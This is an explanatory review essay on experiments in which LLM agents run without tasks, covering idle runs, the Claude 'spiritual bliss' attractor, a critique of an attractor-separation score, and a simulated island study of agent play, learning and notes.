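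Szeider's prompt includes concrete details, and almost all of them concern the agent's own odd situation: the cycles, the persistent memory, and the operator who hosts the system. A model that continues text has little else in its context to write about, so it's not very surprising that 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. A prompt of the same length describing a greenhouse might have produced as many runs about growing plants.

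The operator contributed more than one would expect in a task-free run. The Gemini agent began by asking what it was for. The operator answered that the purpose was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first subject. The operator also approved its definition of emergence, supplied examples and helped it describe its environment. In the Opus run, the operator's doubts about Gödel redirected the inquiry. Near the end, the agent asked about their conversation as a game, and the operator remarked that it couldn't be an infinite one "since I'm mortal". The agent's closing theory was that limits give an existence its meaning.

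The table fits this worry. Of the six models, the three that wrote to the operator least started all seven projects. Models inclined to philosophy may also tend to write to the operator more, or conversation with a thoughtful person may turn a model towards philosophy. The runs can't distinguish between these explanations. Only o3, with 0.7 messages per run, came close to working without a person.

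### Runs in which almost nothing happened

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) got a very different result from a similar idea in *Read and Ignore*. They built four folders of files, each representing an imaginary public-service workplace, such as a city's budget round or a hospital's ward planning. Each folder contained unfinished business, such as reviews awaiting a decision or gaps in the data, and changed only when the agent changed it. Ten models could read, write and run simple code for up to 50 turns, under prompts such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task."

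In 80.3% of these open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file before its turns or time ran out. In another 2.7%, it read for a while and stopped. It wrote only boilerplate in 6.3%, something that agreed with the records in 9.3%, and something that contradicted them in 1.4%. The agents read the records in 97% of the runs, so they had material to write about. Re-reading the same files took up 27% of all turns across the whole experiment. In one typical run, a small Llama model spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. It also created four empty folders and wrote the same kind of placeholder file three times.

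When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something. With a vaguer instruction to look at the files and "see what needs doing", 19% did, about the same as without it. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model wrote at some point that it needed an instruction.

So we can't assume that a task-free loop will always find something to do. Most of these loops kept running without producing anything. Some of the difference from Szeider's runs comes from the models, since many of the ten were small or old by 2026. Some comes from the definition of idle, which would include an agent that reflected for 50 turns without saving a file, though only about 6% of turns were reflection. But both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4. With Szeider's prompt, it ran experiments on itself and wrote to the operator about eight times per run. With a folder of records and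 a one-line prompt, it produced something in 32% of runs, typically by reading each file once, writing one summary and stopping. The weights were the same, so the scaffold and the prompt must account for most of the change.

Kozachek and Srivastava also compared the workplaces with 1,000 earlier runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models produced something in 16.0% of those earlier runs and 18.7% of the workplace runs, and they ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.79). Whether a model makes things when nobody asks it to seems to be a fairly stable habit, but it is a poor guide to quality. The most productive model, Apertus-8B, made something in 90% of its runs, but about two thirds of the runs in which it wrote a file contained only boilerplate.

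### Two copies of Claude

Two instances can converse without an operator, and each keeps receiving text it didn't write. Anthropic described such conversations in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 report on tests of the model. The testers connected two instances and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90 to 100% of conversations, the instances quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most were producing what the card calls spiritual, metaphysical or poetic content. They wrote about cosmic unity, used Sanskrit words and exchanged emoji. Some conversations ended with messages containing only blank space or a stage direction for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all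 but one. One transcript contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that nobody had intentionally trained the model towards it. An attractor is a style or subject that long conversations settle into wherever they start. Even in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with fragments of Buddhist scripture.

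The testers also gave the instances a way to end the conversation, and the instances used it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had usually not reached the spiritual stage. So in the longer conversations, the scaffold kept prompting them after the point where they would have stopped. Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, and his colleague Fish describe a similar sequence in the interview *Claude Finds God*. They say that two instances discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and then enter the spiritual state.

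### Measuring where a conversation settles

Word counts work for a state as peculiar as this one. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, wanted a measure that would also pick up less colourful ones. They had pairs of instances debate 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns each, with one instance for and one against. (Their interest was in where the debate went, and they didn't score the answers for accuracy.)

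They turned every response into a list of 384 numbers with a program that gives similar texts similar lists. From each list they subtracted the average for its topic, so that a debate about guns and a debate about schools could end in the same place if their style was the same. A model's endpoints are the lists for its final responses, one per topic. Ko and Geiping then compared two quantities. $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model $A$'s endpoints from their own centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance from an endpoint of $A$ to an endpoint of another model $B$. The separation score uses the nearest other model:

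$$S(A) = \frac{\min_B d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

The scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above one as a sign that a model has its own region.

Unfortunately, the score can't be below one. If $D$ is the distance between the two centres, then $d^2(A,B)$ always equals $W(A) + W(B) + D^2$, which gives

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + D^2}{W(A)}.$$

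A model can score 2 even when it is indistinguishable from another model. Suppose the endpoints were points on a line, and two models' debates each ended at 1 and 3. Then $W$ is 1 for the first model, the average squared distance between the two sets is 2, and the first model scores 2. Four of the eight models score below 2, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Ko and Geiping could afford to run for only ten turns and which scores 1.84. Even a high score may partly reflect a neighbour whose endpoints are widely scattered.

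Their other evidence is better. All the models' debates start in a shared region and move apart over successive turns, which wouldn't happen if the opening determined everything. The models' conversations also separated when both instances had the neutral role of discussant, so arguing for and against didn't cause the separation. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three different random seeds, each model's conversations returned to similar regions. These checks rely largely on plotted paths, but their results agree.

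The regions also correspond to recognisable habits. Another model scored each turn for eight traits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen 3.5 was next at 0.12. When different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Haiku also made its partners comment on the conversation more.

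### Which newer models reach the spiritual state

For more than a year, the spiritual state seemed peculiar to Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran similar conversations with seven models from six companies. In each conversation, two instances of the same model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each stretch to one of six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and a collapse into symbols.

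Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. So the state isn't limited to one company's models, and models from the same company can differ in whether they reach it.

The prompt may have contributed to this behavior. It invited the instances to explore any direction "that calls to you", to pursue "whatever emerges naturally" and to "engage authentically", which is already close to the language of a meditation retreat. The 2026 models may also have read about the 2025 ones, since the story spread widely online, and Bowman thinks descriptions of Claude's behavior influence how later models behave. The study included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in its questionnaires but not in its conversations, so it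 doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still do this.

The drift also changes what a model writes afterwards. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a model a questionnaire with a finished conversation in its context, the model became less likely to endorse mechanical explanations of the world and more likely to describe nature as conscious.

### Small biases that add up

The most popular explanation comes from a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. It starts from an experiment in which people had ChatGPT copy an image, then copy the copy, and so on hundreds of times. The series ended in caricatures of black people, whoever was in the original picture. The post attributes this to a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which is too small to notice in one picture but adds up because each copy starts from the last one. If Anthropic trained Claude to be warm,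 curious and open-minded, Claude may have a similarly slight leaning towards the spiritual, which would build up in the same way when two instances answer each other.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose we score the tone of each message from 0 (strictly practical) to 100 (entirely spiritual). Each reply keeps a share $c$ of the previous message's tone and adds $b$ points from the model's own leaning:

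$$w_{t+1} = c\,w_t + b.$$

If $c$ is below one, the tone settles at $b/(1-c)$. Suppose the leaning $b$ is 2 points. A person who keeps asking about a wilting plant might remove half of the tone at every turn, so $c = 0.5$ and the tone settles at 4, which is too low for anyone to notice. Two instances that mirror each other closely might have $c = 0.96$, and their tone would settle at 50.

| Messages so far | With a person | Two instances, practical start | Two instances, spiritual start |
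|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 17 | 83 |
| 30 | 4 | 35 | 65 |
| 60 | 4 | 46 | 54 |

The model has the same leaning in every column. The values in the last two columns approach the same value from opposite ends, so that value is an attractor. Conversations by a model with zero leaning would drift back towards the practical, which could also explain why some models never reach the spiritual state.

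Astral Codex Ten calls the idea "just a theory", and it doesn't explain everything. Bowman finds it about right, but Fish is surprised that this one leaning of Claude's dominates the others nearly every time. He also points out that the conversations move through distinct phases, from sober philosophy to something manic and then to calm and near silence. Simple amplification should instead make philosophical talk more and more philosophical. A single quantity rising towards a limit can't reproduce that sequence, so there must be at least several leanings, with one taking over from another.

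In Ko and Geiping's discussions without assigned sides, each instance rated its own position on the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. The models settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, but they didn't become steadily more extreme. This fits the calculation above, in which the tone stops at a limit, but contradicts the looser idea that any small bias will grow until it takes over the conversation.

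Prompts can evidently prevent the spiritual state, since Bowman says an experimenter who steers towards something else won't get it. Replacing it with a chosen alternative seems harder. Bowman tried to provoke a darker, prophetic style that other people had reported from long Claude conversations, but he got almost none of it and kept getting the spiritual style instead.

### Habits and aims

This is good evidence that models have stable habits. o3 starts projects, Opus theorises about itself, and Haiku comments on the conversation. Some of these habits persist across topics, random seeds and environments. But motivation, in the sense used here, requires the system to select an aim and pursue it. An attractor doesn't show this, because a system can reliably reach the same state from many starting points without aiming for it, as a river reaches the sea.

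The models' statements about their own feelings don't settle the question. Anthropic showed transcripts of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself to the model, which concluded that the conversations "ought to be continued". But instances that could end such a conversation did so after about seven turns. In a more systematic test, Szeider replaced the model with another one at the end of each run, kept the history, and asked the agent to rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with those of Claude Sonnet 4. The ratings evidently depended heavily on the transcript in the context.

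Making the same swap halfway through a run would be a useful test of aims. Suppose Claude Opus takes over o3's ant project after the fifth cycle, with the notes and transcript intact. If Opus continues with the algorithm, what looked like o3's aim was mostly in the text, where any model could pick it up. If Opus drops the ants and starts writing about the nature of identity, the habit in its weights outweighs the project's influence.

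Another test would keep o3 but clear its context, leaving two unlabeled, half-finished projects in the memory, one its own and one of similar quality from a different run. A model with a general habit of doing projects should take up either one about equally often. A preference for its own would be more interesting, though the experimenter would have to rule out that o3 just finds its own style of notes easier to follow. The experimenter could then make the preferred project harder, for example by having the memory tool fail on every note about ants. An agent that has adopted an aim should look for a workaround, while one with only a habit should readily start something else.

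The prompt and the operator are easier to control. An experimenter could run each model perhaps 20 times under each of several prompts, including one that doesn't mention exploration, cycles or enjoyment and one that describes a greenhouse in detail. The operator could reply to everything with the same neutral sentence. If Opus still turned to its own nature under the greenhouse prompt, the evidence for the habit would be much stronger than it is now. Every version should also let the agent stop for good, because without that option, continuing doesn't show that it wants to go on.

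Longer runs would be most useful for studying the projects. Szeider's runs ended after ten cycles, while o3 was still planning to fix its bugs. One of the island agents was answering every prompt with a dot, but at a much later stage. Several hundred cycles, with a computer that runs the code, would presumably show whether the negative pheromone works. The agent might then drop a failed idea and use what it learned from the failure to choose its next project, or it might start another knowledge base and come back to ants.

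## Does self-chosen activity build skill, and is it motivated?

Cloos and colleagues built a simulated island where an agent can test an idea about throwing by throwing something and measuring where it goes. The o3 agent in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, by contrast, had no way to run its ant program. After the island agents had spent 30 hours without a task, the researchers tested whether they had got better at anything.

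### Thirty hours on an island

Each of the thirteen agents was a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, a narrow column called the Spire, is too tall to jump onto. The agent receives only a text list of every object with its position, size and colour, and it can move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. There is no score. The researchers also hid a feature that makes new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

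Every hour, the scaffold clears the agent's context and resets the island. The agent keeps only its files, mainly a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Each session opens with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stops, the scaffold sends "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

Nathan Cloos told reporters that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, according to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026). The agents still got a fair amount of direction. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent as curious. A blank knowledge file comes with instructions to mark entries as verified or as hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows those instructions will look somewhat scientific whatever its motives.

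From the same start, the agents did very different things. Agent 9 tried to reach the Spire in its first hour and failed. It had recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but it later tried placing it again at a greater height and got it onto a platform next to the Spire. It then stacked cubes on top and jumped across. Later it spelled its name in 31 cubes, accidentally threw the ring into the ocean, and built a heart in its memory.

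Agent 12 never climbed onto a platform. It laid out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It chose each one by reading the list of earlier figures in its notes and picking a shape that was missing, such as a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.

Some agents also spent time doing nothing. Agent 9, which built the galaxy, replied with just dots. Cloos and colleagues label these stretches as resting, because the agents often describe them in the transcripts as a deliberate break. But the system prompt also includes a warning not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic message. A dot is about the shortest possible reply, so agent 9 could have been resting or just following that instruction.

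### A discovery about throwing

In its sixth hour, agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping. Its standing throws had reached a height of 19.55. It expected the jumping throw to reach about 26, but it reached 32.24, a result the agent said it didn't fully understand.

A higher release point would explain some extra height, but the cube might also have picked up some of the agent's upward speed. To tell these apart, agent 1 decided to throw the cube while falling. If only the release point mattered, the cube should still go higher than in a standing throw, but if it picked up the agent's speed, the downward motion should reduce its height. The agent wrote that it expected a lower peak, and measured 16.27.

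The island's code shows that it was right. For a throw in direction $\hat d$ at speed $s$ (at most 10), the object leaves with velocity

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $\hat y$ points straight up and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ is the agent's own velocity. A standing throw straight up at full speed leaves at 16 units per second. If the agent is rising at 10, the cube leaves at 19.5. Height above the release point grows with the square of the speed, so the cube rises about 1.5 times as far.

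Cloos and colleagues hadn't known the island worked this way. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added the last term when it wrote the code. Six of the thirteen agents found the effect and tested it properly, three of them within ten hours. None of the 26 agents on two smaller Claude models (thirteen on each) did, but they ran for only ten hours.

The agents' reasoning was uneven. Agent 1 called a delay of 0.10 seconds between jumping and throwing "OPTIMAL" when that was only the shortest delay the agent had tried. In another case, an agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

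### Whether experience helped

To measure learning, the researchers gave each experienced agent an hour to pursue a set goal in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with new ones that had the same model and files, but without anything written during the 30 hours.

| Goal | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; best was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; best was 6 |
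| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same; all beat 4 blocks |

An agent that doesn't know about the rock can be expected to build at most two towers, since twelve cubes are enough for only two. If the 30 hours had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 against 2 would occur about 4% of the time, so the tower result isn't overwhelming evidence by itself. The Spire results point the same way. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent may be able to learn what it needs for the tallest tower within the hour.

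That can happen with the rock too. One new agent built two towers and declared its goal met. While exploring afterwards, it carried the rock down from a platform and noticed an extra cube nearby. It threw the rock to check, got more cubes, and went on to build five towers. So for some agents, the 30 hours may have mainly provided a head start.

The experiment also doesn't test whether experience helps more when the agent chooses what to do. The new agents had no earlier experience of any kind, so the results show only that experience helps. Researchers could test the effect of choice by giving a third group 30 hours of assigned practice, or an instruction to learn whatever might be useful later. That group wouldn't spend whole sessions on sailboats and might well do better on the towers. But it might also miss the jumping throw, because nobody would assign practice in a technique that nobody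 knew existed. The chance of discovering such techniques is the best argument for letting agents play.

### Erasing a technique, and erasing a mistake

The weights never changed, so whatever the agents learned had to be in their files. Cloos and colleagues checked this by erasing every mention of one technique from an agent's notes and comparing that agent with an unedited copy. They ran each version five times on every goal, for one hour per run.

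Agent 2 built six towers on average with all its notes, but only two without its notes on the rock. Its other scores didn't change. Agent 1 normally landed a block on the Spire after 60 seconds, but took 19 minutes without its notes on throwing while jumping. It still got more objects onto the Spire without those notes, probably because it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. So a true and useful note can still make an agent worse at something if the agent relies on it too much.

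Here skill accumulates in a file, as with the saved note about Plant's function. The edits show this unusually clearly because they remove one skill and leave the others mostly intact. But Cloos and colleagues chose these agents, and all five runs use the same set of notes, so the edits don't show how often notes work this well.

Notes also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 knew about the rock but was among the weakest tower builders. It had written in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, its tallest tower got significantly taller. Cloos and colleagues say on their project page that a superstition about placing blocks, presumably this one, cut an agent's tower count by a factor of about ten.

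Agent 12's mistake was harder to escape. It recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts it by only about 0.02 units, then noted that climbing was a dead end. The other twelve agents all found that they could get onto platforms by jumping while moving. Agent 12 could have found this out in a few seconds at any time, but it had advised itself not to try, and it never got onto a platform in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. Unlike a model that trains on its own majority votes, it had outside correction available, but it never sought it.

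Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their notes, since different agents make different mistakes. Twelve agents disagreed with agent 12, so even a vote would have corrected it. But if missing notes counted as disagreement, the vote would also have rejected the jumping throw, which fewer than half of the agents had properly worked out.

### Four signs of play

Better scores don't establish motivation, since a person can learn a lot from a job they hate. For that, Cloos and colleagues turn to older theories of play, including Gordon Burghardt's criteria for recognising it in animals. They find four signs:

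1. The agent makes up its own rules. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
2. It comes back to activities in a changed form. The same agent's throw-and-catch game grew into juggling over more than 20 hours.
3. It engages in make-believe. Agent 10 laid out a clock face with cubes and, at 16:00, went to stand at the four as the hour hand.
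4. It holds its goals lightly and pursues them for their own sake. Agent 1 took a farewell walk through a field of scattered blocks that it knew the next reset would remove.

These are signs in behaviour, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether an agent enjoys anything.

In the paper's most striking example of the fourth sign, Agent 10 audited its own result. It had written a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. This was impossible, because a throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed, worked out that the program was grabbing each cube again just after letting go of it, and cancelled its record. After one failed attempt to correct the timing, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

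No score depended on the audit, and the agent could have kept its fake record. The audit looks like the behavior of someone who cares about doing the juggling properly. But developers also train coding assistants to check whether a program's output makes sense, and that habit could produce the same audit without any interest in juggling.

### How a model counted the play

Cloos and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and list every episode that clearly showed at least one of the signs. They told it that finding nothing was acceptable and that speech alone didn't count. It found 682 episodes in 23 runs, averaging about 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

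However, the definitions are generous. The judge could count any new goal the agent set itself as the first sign, and in a run without a task every goal is self-set, so a busy agent will almost always show it. The fourth sign includes changing or abandoning a goal. In one listed episode, agent 1 tried to put the ring on the Spire, then on a lower platform, then on a third, because the ring didn't fit on the first two. The judge counted this as holding a goal lightly, but an agent that badly wanted the ring on a high platform would have done the same.

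In a separate comparison of three Claude models, Claude Opus 5 scored episodes from 0 to 100 without being told which model had produced them. Opus 4.7 got about five times Haiku 4.5's total on each sign. The totals add up scores over all episodes, so they partly measure how much an agent did. The judge also belongs to the same family as the agents and may find their style of storytelling especially convincing. Opus 4.7, one of the agents compared, sorted the runs into activities such as climbing and sport. Ratings from people who read a sample of the transcripts would be a useful check.

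### Prompts, models and borrowed stories

To test whether the curiosity file, SOUL.md, explained the agents' behaviour, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without it and with a system prompt that contained little more than the workspace's location and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This supports the view that the behaviour comes from the model, although five runs could miss a moderate effect. The agents also still had the knowledge file's instructions about hypotheses and the scaffold's instruction to do whatever they wanted. The list of 682 episodes doesn't include these five runs, so it doesn't show whether removing the file reduced the signs of play.

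Changing the model had a much larger effect. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt and the curiosity file, but did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one GPT agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT agents also spent a larger share of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did. These agents ran in different coding assistants, so the weights may not explain all of the difference. In Szeider's experiment, OpenAI's models were the busy ones, so a model's habits in one setting are evidently a poor guide to its habits in another.

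The automatic message is a bigger problem for the claim of motivation. Cloos and colleagues report that the model frequently signals that it is done, and that without the hourly resets it becomes less active after a few hours and often starts idling. Thirty hours of activity therefore shows that the scaffold kept the agents going. What an agent did after each message is still informative, because the message invited it to do "whatever you want to do" and didn't mention juggling.

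Claude was also trained on a lot of human writing about play. The island contains a body, some blocks and a mountain, and the agents built sundials, constellations and a copy of Stonehenge. Infobae reports that when one agent's tower fell, it arranged three of the fallen blocks and named the result "Hubris". This reads a lot like a story about a clever castaway. Cloos and colleagues answer that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned new facts about a place they had never seen. They are right, but this doesn't show what motivated the agents. A model continuing a story about a curious castaway would still have to throw things on this island, and would learn its physics by doing so.

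Some agents also announced their achievements in the island's chat, although there were no other players. Agent 10 posted about its juggling monument, and agent 1 wrote that its fingerprints were on the world. Children at play also announce what they have done, but these posts could instead reflect an assistant's habit of reporting results to a user.

UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports a similar reaction from a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. She was impressed and thought the models might really be playing, but said the paper didn't establish that they were.

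### An agent that had to invent tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a more heavily directed agent. Before each run, its scaffold prompts the model to come up with a task. The model then writes and runs code to solve it and can save notes to a file for the next run. The system prompt also encourages the model to be curious and explore its files.

Over several runs, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and the paper attributes the choices to patterns in the training data. Sometimes the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, so it set itself the same one again. When a user asked for more novelty, its next task was different, but it didn't save the request and the effect soon wore off.

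The agent ordered to be spontaneous used Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model than Opus 4.7, so the comparison can't show whether the instruction or the model caused the difference in results. The tasks differed too. Whether a palindrome checker works or fails, the result rarely leads to a new question, whereas a cube that flies six units too high does.

In both experiments, notes helped the agent vary what it did. The small agent's tasks varied most when it recorded each task along with what it did and how it turned out. Agent 12 produced new figures by reading its list and choosing something else. If an experimenter erased that list, agent 12 might well draw another butterfly, in which case some of its apparent taste for variety would be due to its record-keeping.

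### The five conditions, applied to the island

Amayuelas and colleagues don't apply their conditions for curiosity to these agents, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions and the published transcripts. Neither group has endorsed these verdicts.

The criterion of **predicting the environment** was met at least some of the time. Agent 1 wrote down how high a cube would go before throwing it, then compared the result with its prediction. It is harder to judge how often the other agents made such predictions.

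The criterion of **updating from interaction** is probably met, since Agent 1 changed its explanation because of what it measured. But its predictions improved less than its explanation did. It underestimated its first jumping throw by 6 units, and when it later combined the technique with a raised platform, it underestimated the result by 8, predicting 54 and getting 62. Cloos and colleagues had suitable control agents for the proposed test, but they scored the agents' towers, not their predictions.

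**The evidence suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that the agents act in order to learn.** The best evidence is the throw during the fall, because a lower throw was useful only for deciding between two explanations. But this is a single case that the researchers picked out, and the agent may have been following the knowledge file, which asks agents to consider what would refute a hypothesis. The test also requires experimenters to switch off a separate curiosity signal, which these agents don't have, and removing SOUL.md made no clear difference.

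Agents with tasks also provide contrary evidence. Engländer and colleagues found that agents given an extra editing tool became less likely to use a solution they had already seen, apparently because they went straight to the tool's usual routine. An agent without a task has no such routine, which may be why the island agents paid more attention to surprises. The new agent that noticed the extra cube did so only after it believed its task was finished.

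**The retention criterion is met for skills, and probably for predictions.** The hourly resets and memory edits come close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose. Skills survived when the scaffold cleared the context but disappeared when the researchers erased the notes. Stored techniques don't count by themselves, but some notes also support predictions, such as agent 9's table of throwing speeds and heights with a rough formula.

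The agents partly met the criterion of choosing what to investigate. Nobody told them to ask why a cube went six units too high, but they chose their questions within an island that the researchers had built and hidden a technique in. Most scientists also choose questions within a world they didn't make, but Amayuelas and colleagues would want an agent to do more to invent its own problems or measures of success. Agent 10's standard for a real juggling cycle is a small example of such a measure.

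On this reading, the island agents are much closer to curiosity than a loop that only writes questions is, but evidence about why they choose their actions is missing.

### Evidence that would be harder to explain away

Removing SOUL.md left a model that may be curious by default, so an experimenter could start by replacing the file with one that describes the agent as incurious and easily satisfied. The experimenter could also use a plainer knowledge file without the advice about hypotheses. If agents still ran tests like the one with the falling throw, the prompts would be very unlikely to be the cause.

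*TerraLingua* (2026) studies groups of agents in a shared world under different prompts, a design that is useful for this question. One prompt says that the agents have no set goal and lists things they might do, such as explore, cooperate or fight. Another encourages them to invent and create, and a third gives only the rules of the world. On the island, researchers could switch prompts halfway through a run. If agent 1 kept working on its juggling after the prompt stopped mentioning freedom or exploration, its aim would have persisted without that wording.

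The next step would be to limit the number of commands each agent gets per hour, so that drawing a figure leaves fewer for other activities. At present, agent 12 gives up nothing to draw a figure on the ground, because it has an hour to fill and nothing else it must do. A figure of twelve cubes takes about 48 commands, since the agent has to walk to each cube, pick it up, walk back and place it. With 200 commands, agent 12 could draw a figure and still do plenty besides. With 60, it would have to give up nearly everything else, and with 40 it would have to settle for a smaller figure. An agent that wants to draw should cut back on other activities and adapt its designs before it stops drawing, whereas one that is only filling time should switch to something that takes fewer commands.

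A long list of figures in the notes could produce the same persistence, so the experimenter would need to give the notes to a different model, the same control as for o3's ant project. If that model were just as persistent, the aim would mostly be in the notes. The whole system might still count as motivated, but anyone could add or remove that motivation by editing the notes.

To test for curiosity, the researchers could add two new rocks to the island. When dropped hard, the grey rock would produce a random number of cubes, and the red rock would produce a number that depends on the height of the drop, by a rule the agent can work out. Both would give the same number on average, so neither would be better for building. A curious agent should try both, lose interest in the grey rock once it's clear there is nothing to learn, and keep throwing the red one until it can predict the result,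 then lose interest in that too. An agent that only likes surprises would keep throwing the grey rock, just as the agent with the error rule kept watching the coin. An agent that only wants cubes wouldn't care which rock it threw.
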